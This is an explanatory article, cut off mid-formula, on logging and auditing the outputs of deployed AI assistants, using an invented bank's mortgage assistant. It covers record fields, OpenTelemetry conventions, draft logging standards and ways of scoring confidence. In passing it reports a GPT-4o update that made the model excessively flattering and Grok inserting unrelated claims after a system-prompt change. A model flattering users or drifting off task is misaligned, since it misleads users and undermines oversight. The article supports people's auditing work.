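# Logging and auditing the outputs of deployed AI assistants: confidence, escalation flags and response time

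## What an output log is and who uses it

An output log is a set of records of the answers an AI assistant has given. Each time the assistant answers, the software around it can write one structured entry, called an output record, with the time, the model's name, the settings in force and often the text of the answer. Banks logged payments and logins long before they had chatbots. Logging is harder with language models because their output is free text that varies from one run to the next, and because the company that runs an assistant often did not build the model.

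The operator is the organisation that runs an assistant for its users (EU law calls it the deployer). The model supplier is the company that makes or serves the underlying model. Computer Weekly's *US mortgage provider moves beyond ‘superficial AI integrations’* (2026) describes one such pair, the American mortgage lender Pennymac and Amazon Web Services, whose generative AI tools it uses. An auditor is anyone, inside or outside the operator, who later examines the records to determine how the assistant behaved.

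One example is an invented bank whose mortgage assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, or about 25,000 a week. All figures for this bank are made up for illustration. The bank is based on a scenario in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), written to show why such records matter. Real banks use similar tools. At TD, an AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications (Crosman, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, 2026). Bank of America's assistant works alongside its service staff (PYMNTS, *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI*, 2026), whereas the invented assistant answers customers itself.

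### The parts of a deployed assistant

A model on its own only turns input into output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term AI system for one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. For example, one of the official definitions that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects describes ChatGPT as a GPT-4o model joined to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

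A customer asks the mortgage assistant whether a salary of 52,000 will support a loan of 250,000. The bank's code, which engineers call scaffolding, places the question inside a longer text. That text opens with the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions (answer only questions about mortgages, for instance), and it may include passages that a search step has fetched from the bank's lending policies. The model processes all of this together. It can also request a tool, which is a program outside the model, such as one that looks up today's rates. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the input. A filter then checks the model's answer for content that the bank forbids before the customer sees it.

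A fault in any of these parts can look to the customer like a fault in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a limit on lookups and gives generic advice instead. Someone with only the text of the answer would have trouble telling why. The paper also describes a real case from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a modification of the system prompt. An investigator who had recorded only the model's name would have found no change to explain it.

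### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. In the formula that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives, where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

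$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the mortgage assistant has written "You could consider a", and at temperature 1 the next token is "fixed" with probability 60%, "tracker" with 30% and "variable" with 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. So even at the lower setting, about one customer in five first hears about a tracker mortgage, whose rate follows a benchmark such as the central bank's, while most hear about a fixed rate. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two answers can differ more as they continue.

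The same input often yields different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the outputs should match, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model (one whose weights anyone can download) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

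The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends very slightly on the order of addition. A supplier's server handles many people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with the load, and this can change the order of addition. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference is enough to change which one the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but the new arithmetic was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with their better version.

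How much this matters depends on how strongly the model's probabilities favour one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The answers that vary most are therefore likely to be those where no token was clearly the most probable, and an auditor will probably care more about those than the rest.

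Cloud suppliers may also change the model itself by putting a new version behind the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. The answers then change even if the operator has changed nothing. A supplier may struggle to explain the effects of its own update. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

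To establish what it told a customer in March, the bank therefore needs a copy of the answer stored at the time. It cannot find out by asking the assistant the same question in August.

### Transcripts, metadata and metrics

The transcript is what the customer typed and what the assistant replied. Structured metadata are labelled fields stored with the transcript or in place of it, such as the time, the model version or whether a member of staff took over. Software can count, sort and search these fields. An aggregate metric is a total or an average over many answers, such as the share of cases that went to staff last week, so it cannot be used to identify the one answer a customer is complaining about.

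At the invented bank's volume, a reviewer who needs two minutes per transcript would take more than 3,300 hours to read a month's answers, which is full-time work for about 20 people. With metadata, an analyst can find every answer produced under one version of the system prompt on one afternoon and read only those. Averages are easy to monitor, but they hide short episodes. Suppose 1% of answers are normally wrong, and a bad prompt doubles that rate for one day before an engineer withdraws it. The bank gives about 3,600 answers a day, so roughly 36 more customers get a wrong answer, but the monthly error rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%, which hardly anyone would notice on a chart.

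Researchers differ on how much of the text an operator should keep. Ezell and colleagues want operators and suppliers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period, because investigators need them to reconstruct an incident. Ojewale and colleagues favour metadata over raw text, to protect privacy. Their sample software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. The hash can confirm whether a given text is the original but cannot be used to recover a lost one. Their wider design lets the log point to fuller records under tighter access controls, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. In a dispute about advice, though, somebody must hold the full text, because the bank cannot judge from a hash whether the answer was unsuitable.

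### Who reads the records

Engineers read logs to find faults. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can attach a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the matching logs. Risk and compliance staff read logs to check whether the assistant stayed within the uses that the organisation approved. Outside auditors may want to check the same thing, but they typically have limited access to a company's internal processes and logs, which is one reason Ojewale and colleagues want the records kept in a form that others can check.

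Regulators also read output logs, and some have begun to describe what they would like to find in them. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms, suggests that monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people review the outputs. These are points for firms to consider, not new rules, and FINRA does not supervise mortgage lending as such. But the suggestion about model versions is relevant to the bank in the scenario, which lacks such a record.

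Courts are the last group to use output logs, and they give operators the least warning. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia confidential, and ordered their release with most redactions removed. Missing logs can also lead to disputes. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that the New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright asked a judge to sanction the company, which they accuse of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. An operator takes a risk if it keeps only the logs its engineers find useful.

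### The mortgage complaint

In the scenario by Ojewale and colleagues, a retail bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions. It can explain products, estimate what a customer can afford and direct people to the right staff, while human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. The bank buys a base model from a supplier and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. A risk committee approves the model and the training data. Engineers write the prompt templates, choose the settings that control the length and variety of answers, connect the assistant to the product catalogue and add filters. They release it to some web and mobile users behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen groups, and keep updating it.

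Months later, a branch loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's guidance, but the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, then said the recommended mortgage was unsuitable for someone with that income and risk profile. Risk and compliance staff open a review. They need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live at the time, but the evidence is scattered across experiment trackers, software release logs, configuration files and email threads. BankGPT is fictional, but according to the paper that describes it, many current deployments scatter their records in this way.

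The supplier may not be able to fill the gap. In 2025, Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and for longer if they violated its usage policies or the law required it. If a complaint took four months to surface, the supplier would normally have deleted its copy by then, and the invented bank would have given another 400,000 answers. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an assistant helps people make financial decisions, as this one does.

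An investigator who took up the complaint would want to ask at least the following:

- What did the customer ask, and what exactly did the assistant reply?
- Which version of the supplier's model answered, and which of the bank's fine-tuned versions?
- Which system prompt, prompt template and temperature were in force at that minute?
- Which policy documents and interest rates reached the model, and did any lookup fail?
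- Did a filter step in? Did the assistant pass the case to a member of staff, and if not, should it have?
- Did the approved rollout cover this customer? Who approved it, and had anyone made an emergency change since?
- How confident was the assistant in its answer, and was the answer in fact wrong under the bank's lending rules?
- How many other customers received similar advice from the same configuration?

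The answers would come from different places. A clock in the bank's software can supply the time of the reply. The model's name may be only a label that the supplier sent back, and the label can stay the same while the model changes. Someone must judge later, using the lending rules, whether the advice was unsuitable. If the record contains a confidence of 90%, that number may have come from the model whose answer is in dispute. Which items on the investigator's list can an output record answer, and who or what wrote each value in it?

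## The fields of a log record

An output record for one answer from the invented mortgage assistant could look like the example below. It is in JSON, a text format that stores each value under a label. The customer received this answer in March and complained about it in July.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.4",
  "record_id": "rec-58213",
  "conversation_id": "conv-7741",
  "trace_id": "t-90ac",
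  "response_id": "resp-4f2e",
  "content_ref": "store/2026-03-12/58213",
  "model_requested": "mortgage-assistant",
  "model_returned": "mortgage-assistant-ft7",
  "base_model": "supplier-model-2026-02-10",
  "config_id": "cfg-118",
  "system_prompt_version": "sp-31",
  "lending_policy_version": "lp-2026-03",
  "temperature": 0.5,
  "max_tokens": 600,
  "input_tokens": 2140,
  "output_tokens": 212,
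  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"name": "get_rates", "status": "ok", "ms": 180},
    {"name": "check_affordability", "status": "timeout", "ms": 1000}
  ],
  "started_at": "2026-03-12T10:22:07.120Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-03-12T10:22:10.480Z",
  "confidence": {
    "value": 0.90,
    "method": "stated_by_model",
    "elicitation_prompt_version": "conf-4"
  },
  "escalation": {
    "check_ran": true,
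    "flag": false,
    "trigger": null,
    "threshold": 0.70
  },
  "review": {
    "result": "unsuitable",
    "reviewer": "underwriter-12",
    "rules_version": "lp-2026-03",
    "reviewed_at": "2026-07-20"
  }
}
```

The identifiers connect this record to others. The conversation identifier groups all the answers in one chat, the trace identifier locates the timed steps that produced this answer, and the response identifier is the supplier's number for the answer. The content reference points to the full question and answer, which the bank keeps in a separate store that fewer people can open.

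A finish reason of "stop" means that the model ended its answer before reaching the 600-token limit. The list of tool calls shows that the affordability check gave no result within one second, and the assistant answered without it. The software then prompted the model for the probability that its answer was right, using version 4 of a fixed question (the elicitation prompt), and the model output 90%. That was above the bank's escalation threshold of 70%, so the case did not go to a member of staff.

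### Measured, judged and self-reported values

| Fields in the sample | Class | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record, conversation and trace identifiers; content reference; times; tool calls | Measured | The bank's software writes them as each step happens |
| Requested model and base model; configuration, prompt, policy and schema versions; temperature; token limit | Measured | The bank's software copies the settings it used |
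| Returned model, response identifier, token counts, finish reason | Measured | The bank's software copies them from the supplier's response |
| Confidence value | Self-reported | The model gives a number for its own answer |
| Confidence method and elicitation prompt version | Measured | The bank's software copies the settings it used |
| Escalation fields | Measured, but dependent on a self-reported value | The bank's software compares the confidence with the threshold |
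| Review result | Judged | An underwriter applies the lending rules |
| Reviewer, rules version, review date | Measured | The bank's review software writes them |

An auditor checks each class differently. A measured field can be wrong, because clocks drift and code has bugs, but the auditor can usually compare it with a second instrument, such as the bank's web server, which also records when the answer went out. A judged field depends on who judged and by what rules, so the auditor can ask another underwriter to judge the same answer and see whether the two agree. A self-reported field comes from the model whose answer is in dispute, and nothing else in the record confirms it.

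The wrong answer does not prove that 90% was a bad estimate, because one in ten answers rated at 90% would be wrong even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. An auditor can only test calibration across many records that have both a confidence value and a review result, so the sample keeps the two together.

Measured fields have limits too: for the returned model, the bank's software observed only the supplier's label, not which model ran.

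The escalation flag is harder to classify. The software compared 0.90 with 0.70, so the flag is a measured field, but it is only as reliable as the confidence score the model supplied. If the customer had typed "let me talk to someone" and the software had a rule for that phrase, the flag would not depend on the model. If a second model had read the conversation and decided that the customer was in financial difficulty, the flag would depend on a judgement. A record that contains only "escalated: true" does not distinguish these cases, so the trigger needs its own field. The confidence method also needs a field, because the bank could compute the score from the token probabilities instead of asking the model, and that score would be a measured field even if it were also 0.90.

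### OpenTelemetry's names for a model call

The bank can take some of its labels from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data that running software produces about itself. The project's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for fields, so that tools from different companies can read one another's records. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the project set up a group for generative AI in April 2024 because its existing names for web requests and databases did not cover prompts or token counts.

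The basic unit is the span, the record of one timed step. A trace is the record of one whole request and contains all its spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version of April 2026, describes the span for one call to a model and gives each attribute (its word for a field) a requirement level:

| Level | Main attributes of a model call |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, such as "chat"; name of the provider |
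| Required under a condition, mostly that the value is available | Requested model; conversation identifier; random seed; error type if the call failed |
| Recommended | Temperature and token limit; returned model; response identifier; finish reasons; token counts |
| Opt-in | System instructions; input messages; output messages; tool definitions |
| No attribute | Confidence; escalation; prompt version; policy version |

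Most of the sample record's technical fields have a counterpart here. But the bank could meet every strict requirement and still be unable to answer the complaint, because the temperature and the returned model are only recommended fields, and the text of the answer is not logged unless somebody switches that logging on.

Even the required provider name may be wrong. Many companies serve their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so the instrumentation (the code that writes the spans) may record "openai" for another company's model. OpenTelemetry says only that the name should reflect the instrumentation's "best knowledge", and suggests using the model names and the server address to work out which system answered. In Greptime's example, the requested model is "gpt-4o-mini" and the response model is "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The dated name identifies the model much more precisely,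 provided that the supplier changes the name when it changes the model.

Recording message content is opt-in because customers type private information into chats. Greptime describes three options. By default, the operator records no content. The operator can instead put the messages on the span, where they are easy to find but subject to size limits and visible to anyone with access to traces. The third option is to store the messages separately and put only a reference on the span, which the conventions recommend for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. The sample record's content reference follows this third approach, so the bank's engineers can investigate slow answers without seeing customers' private information.

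These names are still changing. The April version has the status "Development", which means that OpenTelemetry has not yet declared it stable. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the repository also has Development status and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, on the main site, lists the attributes that moved. The list includes some that the April model-call span lacks, such as a prompt name and the documents that a search step retrieved, but none for confidence or escalation. The retrieved documents have scores, but these measure each document's relevance to the search, not how likely the answer is to be right. Wang's outline of what the new repository covers also has no confidence or escalation field.

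### Putting confidence into an evaluation event

The nearest thing to a home for the 90% is the evaluation-result event. An event is a record of something that happened at one moment, and it can be attached to a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines this one for the results of checks on a model's output, such as whether an answer was relevant or correct. It has a required name for the measure, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", a free-text explanation and the identifier of the response. The bank could write the model's confidence like this:

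```json
{
  "event_name": "gen_ai.evaluation.result",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "StatedConfidence",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 0.90,
  "gen_ai.response.id": "resp-4f2e"
}
```

This lets any tool that supports the conventions store the number and plot it. But the event has no field for the method or the version of the elicitation prompt, both of which are in the sample record. If the bank rewords that prompt in May and average confidence rises from 82% to 88%, an analyst with only these events cannot tell whether the rise came from better answers or from the new wording.

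The event has no field for the evaluator either. In July the bank would use the same event for the underwriter's review, perhaps with the name "LendingSuitability" and the label "fail". The two events would have the same structure, although the first holds the model's self-assessment and the second a human expert's verdict. Only the name would distinguish them, and each operator chooses its own names. A dashboard that averages every evaluation score for the assistant would mix the two.

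The score's scale is also missing. The example score in the conventions is 4.0, while Greptime's examples are 0.85 and 0.92. OpenTelemetry acknowledges in a note on the label field that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

The bank would do better to record the method in attributes of its own, such as "bank.confidence.method", than in the explanation, which is free text that software cannot search reliably. Outside tools will not be able to interpret these attributes but will usually keep them, and the bank's auditors can read the definitions.

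A review may arrive after the span it evaluates has been deleted. Under the conventions, the event should be attached to that span, or carry the response identifier if the span's own identifier is not available. If the bank deletes its traces after 90 days, the underwriter's verdict in July refers to a span from March that no longer exists. The bank therefore needs to keep at least the output record, with its response identifier, for as long as a complaint might reasonably arrive.

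Escalation fits the evaluation event less well, because passing a customer to a member of staff is an action, not a score. If the assistant does this by calling a tool, the bank can use the conventions to record the call as a tool execution, with its time and the tool's name. This record shows that the handover started, but the bank would still need its own field for what triggered it.

### What the draft logging standards ask for

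OpenTelemetry supplies names but leaves each operator to decide which events to record. Two draft standards address that decision. The first is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for all kinds of AI systems, from chatbots to factory sensors. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the draft text, which the European and international standards bodies are considering in parallel.

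The draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a user's request, its outcome or a software error. Others come from automated monitoring, such as the detection of an input outside the system's intended domain or of drift in the model's behaviour. The rest come from human oversight. For the mortgage assistant, examples of the three might be a customer's question, a filter detecting a question about car loans, and a loan officer overruling the assistant's advice.

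VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information that should be logged under the draft. For errors, this includes the code, message, severity and context, as well as the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback, what the user was told, whether the case was escalated, and how the system recovered. The sample record includes the failed call for the timed-out affordability check, but it has no fields to show whether the software tried again, what it fell back on, or whether the customer learned that the check was missing. The bank should probably add all three, because a customer who knew that nobody had checked affordability might have treated the advice differently.

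VDE's summary lists escalation as part of error handling. A bank that followed the list literally might therefore log escalations caused by software errors but omit cases sent to a person because the model was unsure. The list also does not include a confidence score.

The draft also sets no fixed structure, and entries may range from a JSON object to a screenshot. It lists the typical contents of an entry, including a source identifier that shows which component, user or outside observer generated it. OpenTelemetry's evaluation event lacks this information. An annex gives a data model only as an example, so two banks could both follow the standard and produce logs that could not be searched with the same query. However, the draft requires technical documentation that specifies the log's data structures and justifies the choice of events to log. An auditor should ask for that document before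 opening the log.

The second draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the first and is meant to support the EU's AI Act. Its text, given in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. In the context of the Act's logging article, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A transcript alone would not meet that test, so the bank's record needs version fields.

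Two details of the European draft are useful for escalation and complaints. It defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A case that should have gone to a loan officer but did not would therefore count as an event, even if no software module detected anything to log. The draft also bases how long logs must be kept on the kind of harm. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until it can be identified and traced to its cause, which might take years for a mortgage.

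Neither text was final when Smith reviewed them in June 2026 in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, already used the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026. CEN-CENELEC lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition.

The European draft is further behind. According to its listing, the text was due to go out for comment in February 2025. It went out only on 28 May 2026, even though in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced exceptional measures to speed up the AI Act standards. The comment period ended on 27 July, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from Serbia's standards institute, and CEN-CENELEC lists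 the publication date as May 2027. A bank designing its log now can use both drafts as checklists but cannot yet claim to comply with a finished European standard.

### Defaults that hide missing values

A record can have all the right fields and still contain false values. Suppose that in 4% of the bank's answers the model replies to the confidence question with a sentence instead of a number, and the software can't read it and writes 0. The bank then logs 4,000 false zeros a month. If the true average is 85%, the reported average falls to 81.6%, and an analyst may start looking for a problem with the model. A default of 1 is worse, because those 4,000 answers would all appear certain and none would fall below the escalation threshold.

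The same fault can affect the escalation flag. "False" may mean that the software compared the confidence with the threshold and found no need to escalate, or that the comparison never ran. The sample record uses a separate field, "check_ran", to distinguish the two cases. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry has a rule for token counts: if the instrumentation cannot obtain a count efficiently, it should omit the field rather than estimate the value. The bank could apply that rule to every field and add a short reason for each gap, such as "unreadable reply".

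### Renamed fields

Renaming a field can make a query miss older records. OpenTelemetry renamed its supplier field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", and changed "prompt tokens" to "input tokens" and "completion tokens" to "output tokens". If the bank upgraded its software in April, a query for the year's token use under the new names would return no data for January to March. Because the query would run without an error, a chart of the results would make it look as if the assistant had started work in April.

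Upgrades rarely reach every system at once. Under the conventions, existing instrumentation should keep its old names by default and use the newest ones only if the operator changes a setting, so two of the bank's services could write different names on the same day.

Software makers have found ways to soften this. The AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, used improvised field names such as "provider" and "model". Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)* proposes to write the standard names alongside the old ones and to remove the old ones in a later major version. Until then, old queries keep working, but anyone who adds up both sets of token counts will get double the true figure.

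Arize, which sells a tool for viewing traces, translates field names when it receives a trace. According to its documentation, the product adds fields from another naming scheme, OpenInference, and leaves the original OpenTelemetry fields in place. If a span already has an OpenInference field, that value takes priority. Keeping the raw data is good practice for an audit, but where the two fields disagree, the displayed value may not be the original one, so an auditor should check both. The sample record's schema version is a simpler aid. It identifies the set of field names in use when the software wrote the record.

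### Sampling that drops rare cases

Traces take up space, so engineers often keep only a sample. Suppose that the bank keeps 1% at random, and that a rare fault affects 20 answers a month. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

so in about four months out of five the bank would have no trace of the fault. For any particular complaint, the chance that the record exists is 1%.

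To capture unusual cases, the software has to wait until a request is over before deciding whether to keep its record. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for sampling decisions at the start of a request: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these can show that an answer will be wrong or that a lookup will time out.

If the software keeps a larger share of escalated answers than of other answers, escalations look more common in the log than they are. Suppose a bank escalates 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly answers, and its software keeps the records of all of those and 1% of the other 98,000. The log then contains 2,980 records, 67% of which are escalations, although the true rate is 2%. An analyst can correct for this only if each record includes the probability with which the software kept it.

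The bank probably shouldn't drop any structured records like the sample. Even at a generous 2 kilobytes each, a month's records would take up about 200 megabytes, less than many phone apps. The bank can limit sampling to bulky material, such as detailed traces of answers that nobody has complained about or escalated.

### Several steps in one record

The answer in the sample took four steps, which a trace would show separately (the times are invented, like the rest):

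```text
answer to customer                      3.36 s
├─ model call: asks for two lookups     0.80 s
├─ tool call: get_rates                 0.18 s
├─ tool call: check_affordability       1.00 s   timeout
└─ model call: writes the answer        1.30 s
```

The bank's own code took the remaining 0.08 seconds. If the bank had logged only the question, the final answer and the total time, the record would have shown no obvious problem, because the model stopped normally, its confidence was high, and 3.36 seconds is not alarming. The timeout would not have appeared in the record, and an investigator would probably have blamed the model for a mistake that began with a slow lookup.

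Totals can also mislead by overstating the length of the prompt. In an example from Greptime, an assistant's first model call has 1,523 input tokens and its second has 2,841, of which 1,523 were already in the supplier's cache. Adding the two calls gives 4,364 input tokens, but the longest prompt had only 2,841. The sum is still reasonable for tracking work done.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers runs of this kind. It defines a span for the whole run of an agent (a model that plans steps and uses tools), with a field for the agent's version, and the model and tool calls can be nested under it. These spans exist only if the software writes them. As Wang points out, they also do not expose the model's private reasoning, so an auditor can see that the assistant went ahead without the affordability check but not why.

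A trace can also break where one system passes a request to another. Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside programs. Greptime describes how the assistant's side and the tool's side could each produce a trace with nothing to connect them. Sending the trace identifier with the request fixes this, provided both sides write it into their spans. In a bank, one team may run the chatbot and another the affordability service, so somebody has to make sure both teams do this.

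### Configuration changes stored apart from answers

The sample record identifies the system prompt as "sp-31". This identifier is of little use if nobody can look up the prompt's text, who approved it and what it replaced. In the scenario by Ojewale and colleagues, that information is scattered.

Their remedy is an audit trail that records events in chronological order over the assistant's whole life. For each type of event, their framework specifies which details to record and why. Some events are technical, such as a training run, an evaluation, a deployment or an alert from monitoring. Others are human decisions, such as an approval, a waiver that lets someone skip a normal requirement, or an attestation, in which a named person vouches that something is true. Keeping both kinds in one sequence lets a reviewer reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it.

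For the mortgage complaint, an invented extract might read as follows:

- **2 March, 14:00:** The risk committee approves configuration cfg-117, with system prompt sp-30.
- **12 March, 09:40:** After complaints about slow answers, an engineer releases cfg-118. It cuts the waiting time for tools from five seconds to one, and its new prompt, sp-31, tells the assistant to answer even if a lookup fails. A manager signs a waiver to skip the usual tests.
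- **12 March, 10:22:** The assistant answers the customer under cfg-118.
- **13 March, 09:30:** The engineer withdraws cfg-118.

The customer received the answer 42 minutes after an untested change. An investigator needs both the output record and the list of changes to establish this, and the configuration identifier links the two. The investigator can also use the identifier to find other customers with the same problem. The assistant gave roughly 3,600 answers while cfg-118 was in force, and searching those for a timed-out affordability check would produce a list of the people the bank may need to contact.

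## How a confidence score is produced

The 90% in the sample record is the number the model gave when the software prompted it for its confidence in its answer. The bank could have scored the same answer in several other ways, each of which would probably have produced a different number. The methods differ in cost, in how much access to the model they need, and in what they measure. Some measure something quite different from the chance that the advice is right.

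### Token probability

The model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest score simply multiplies these together. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the product is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. At temperature 1, this is the chance that the model would write exactly this text if it answered again. The product punishes length. The answer in the sample record has 212 tokens, and even if each had a probability of 0.98, the product would be about 1.4%. Engineers therefore often use the geometric mean, which corrects for length:

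$$\bar{P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

This gives 0.881 for the three tokens and 0.98 for the long answer. The second form of the formula uses logarithms because suppliers return token probabilities as logarithms, which developers call log-probabilities or logprobs.

But an average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If the token that decides between a fixed rate and a tracker has a probability of only 0.3, and the other 211 tokens stay at 0.98, the geometric mean falls from 0.980 to 0.975. The bank could score only the tokens that contain the recommendation, but its software would have to find them in free text.

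Token probability also mixes certainty about facts with certainty about wording. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes this problem as surface form competition, in which variants of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", split the probability between them. If the mortgage assistant gives 45% to "fixed" and 40% to "fixed-rate", the same recommendation has a total probability of 85%, and a score of 0.45 greatly understates it. A score can also be too high, because a stock phrase can have a high probability in an answer that is wrong for this customer.

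One remedy is to have the model choose from a short list of options and compare the probabilities it gives each one. This works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a loan is affordable, but not for three paragraphs of advice.

### Which suppliers return token probabilities

The score needs no extra model call, but the supplier has to return token probabilities, and the big suppliers increasingly do not. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", so a bank using them has to choose between reasoning and token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support it, so a bank cannot get token probabilities from them.

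Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025, but newer models later stopped returning them. A forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that requests that had worked until that day now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's developer forum said that the models were working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

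Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* says that the company's interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models ignores the log-probability field. This is harder to notice than Google's error because the request succeeds but returns no log-probabilities. Some OpenAI users have had a similar problem. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer's post, describes getting an empty list of log-probabilities after turning on structured JSON output. If the bank's software turned that empty list into a zero, it would create the false values described earlier.

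An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read every token probability. Other operators often have to choose among methods that need only text.

### Stated confidence and P(True)

The simplest of these methods is to ask the model for a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 return a short answer and a confidence score in one JSON reply. This uses a few more tokens but no extra call. Other researchers ask for a category such as "almost certain", which the software converts to a number.

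The software can also request the score afterwards, as the bank's does, by sending the question and finished answer back to the model with a prompt for the probability that the answer is right. This adds 100,000 calls a month for the bank, and each call includes the whole conversation again. The customer does not have to wait for the second call unless the bank uses the result to decide whether to show the answer.

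P(True) is a way of asking a model for its confidence after an answer has been produced. Meyer and colleagues trace it to 2022 work by Kadavath and others. In its original form, the software asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and reads the probability that the model assigns to "true". Meyer and colleagues chose not to use token probabilities, so they asked the model in a second call to report the probability as a number.

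A log that labels both versions "p_true" hides whether the number is measured or self-reported.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The operator can avoid asking about confidence altogether by putting the customer's question to the model several more times and counting how often the answer comes back the same. If $c$ is the original answer and $K$ is the number of extra samples, the agreement score is

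$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ matches sample } k]$$

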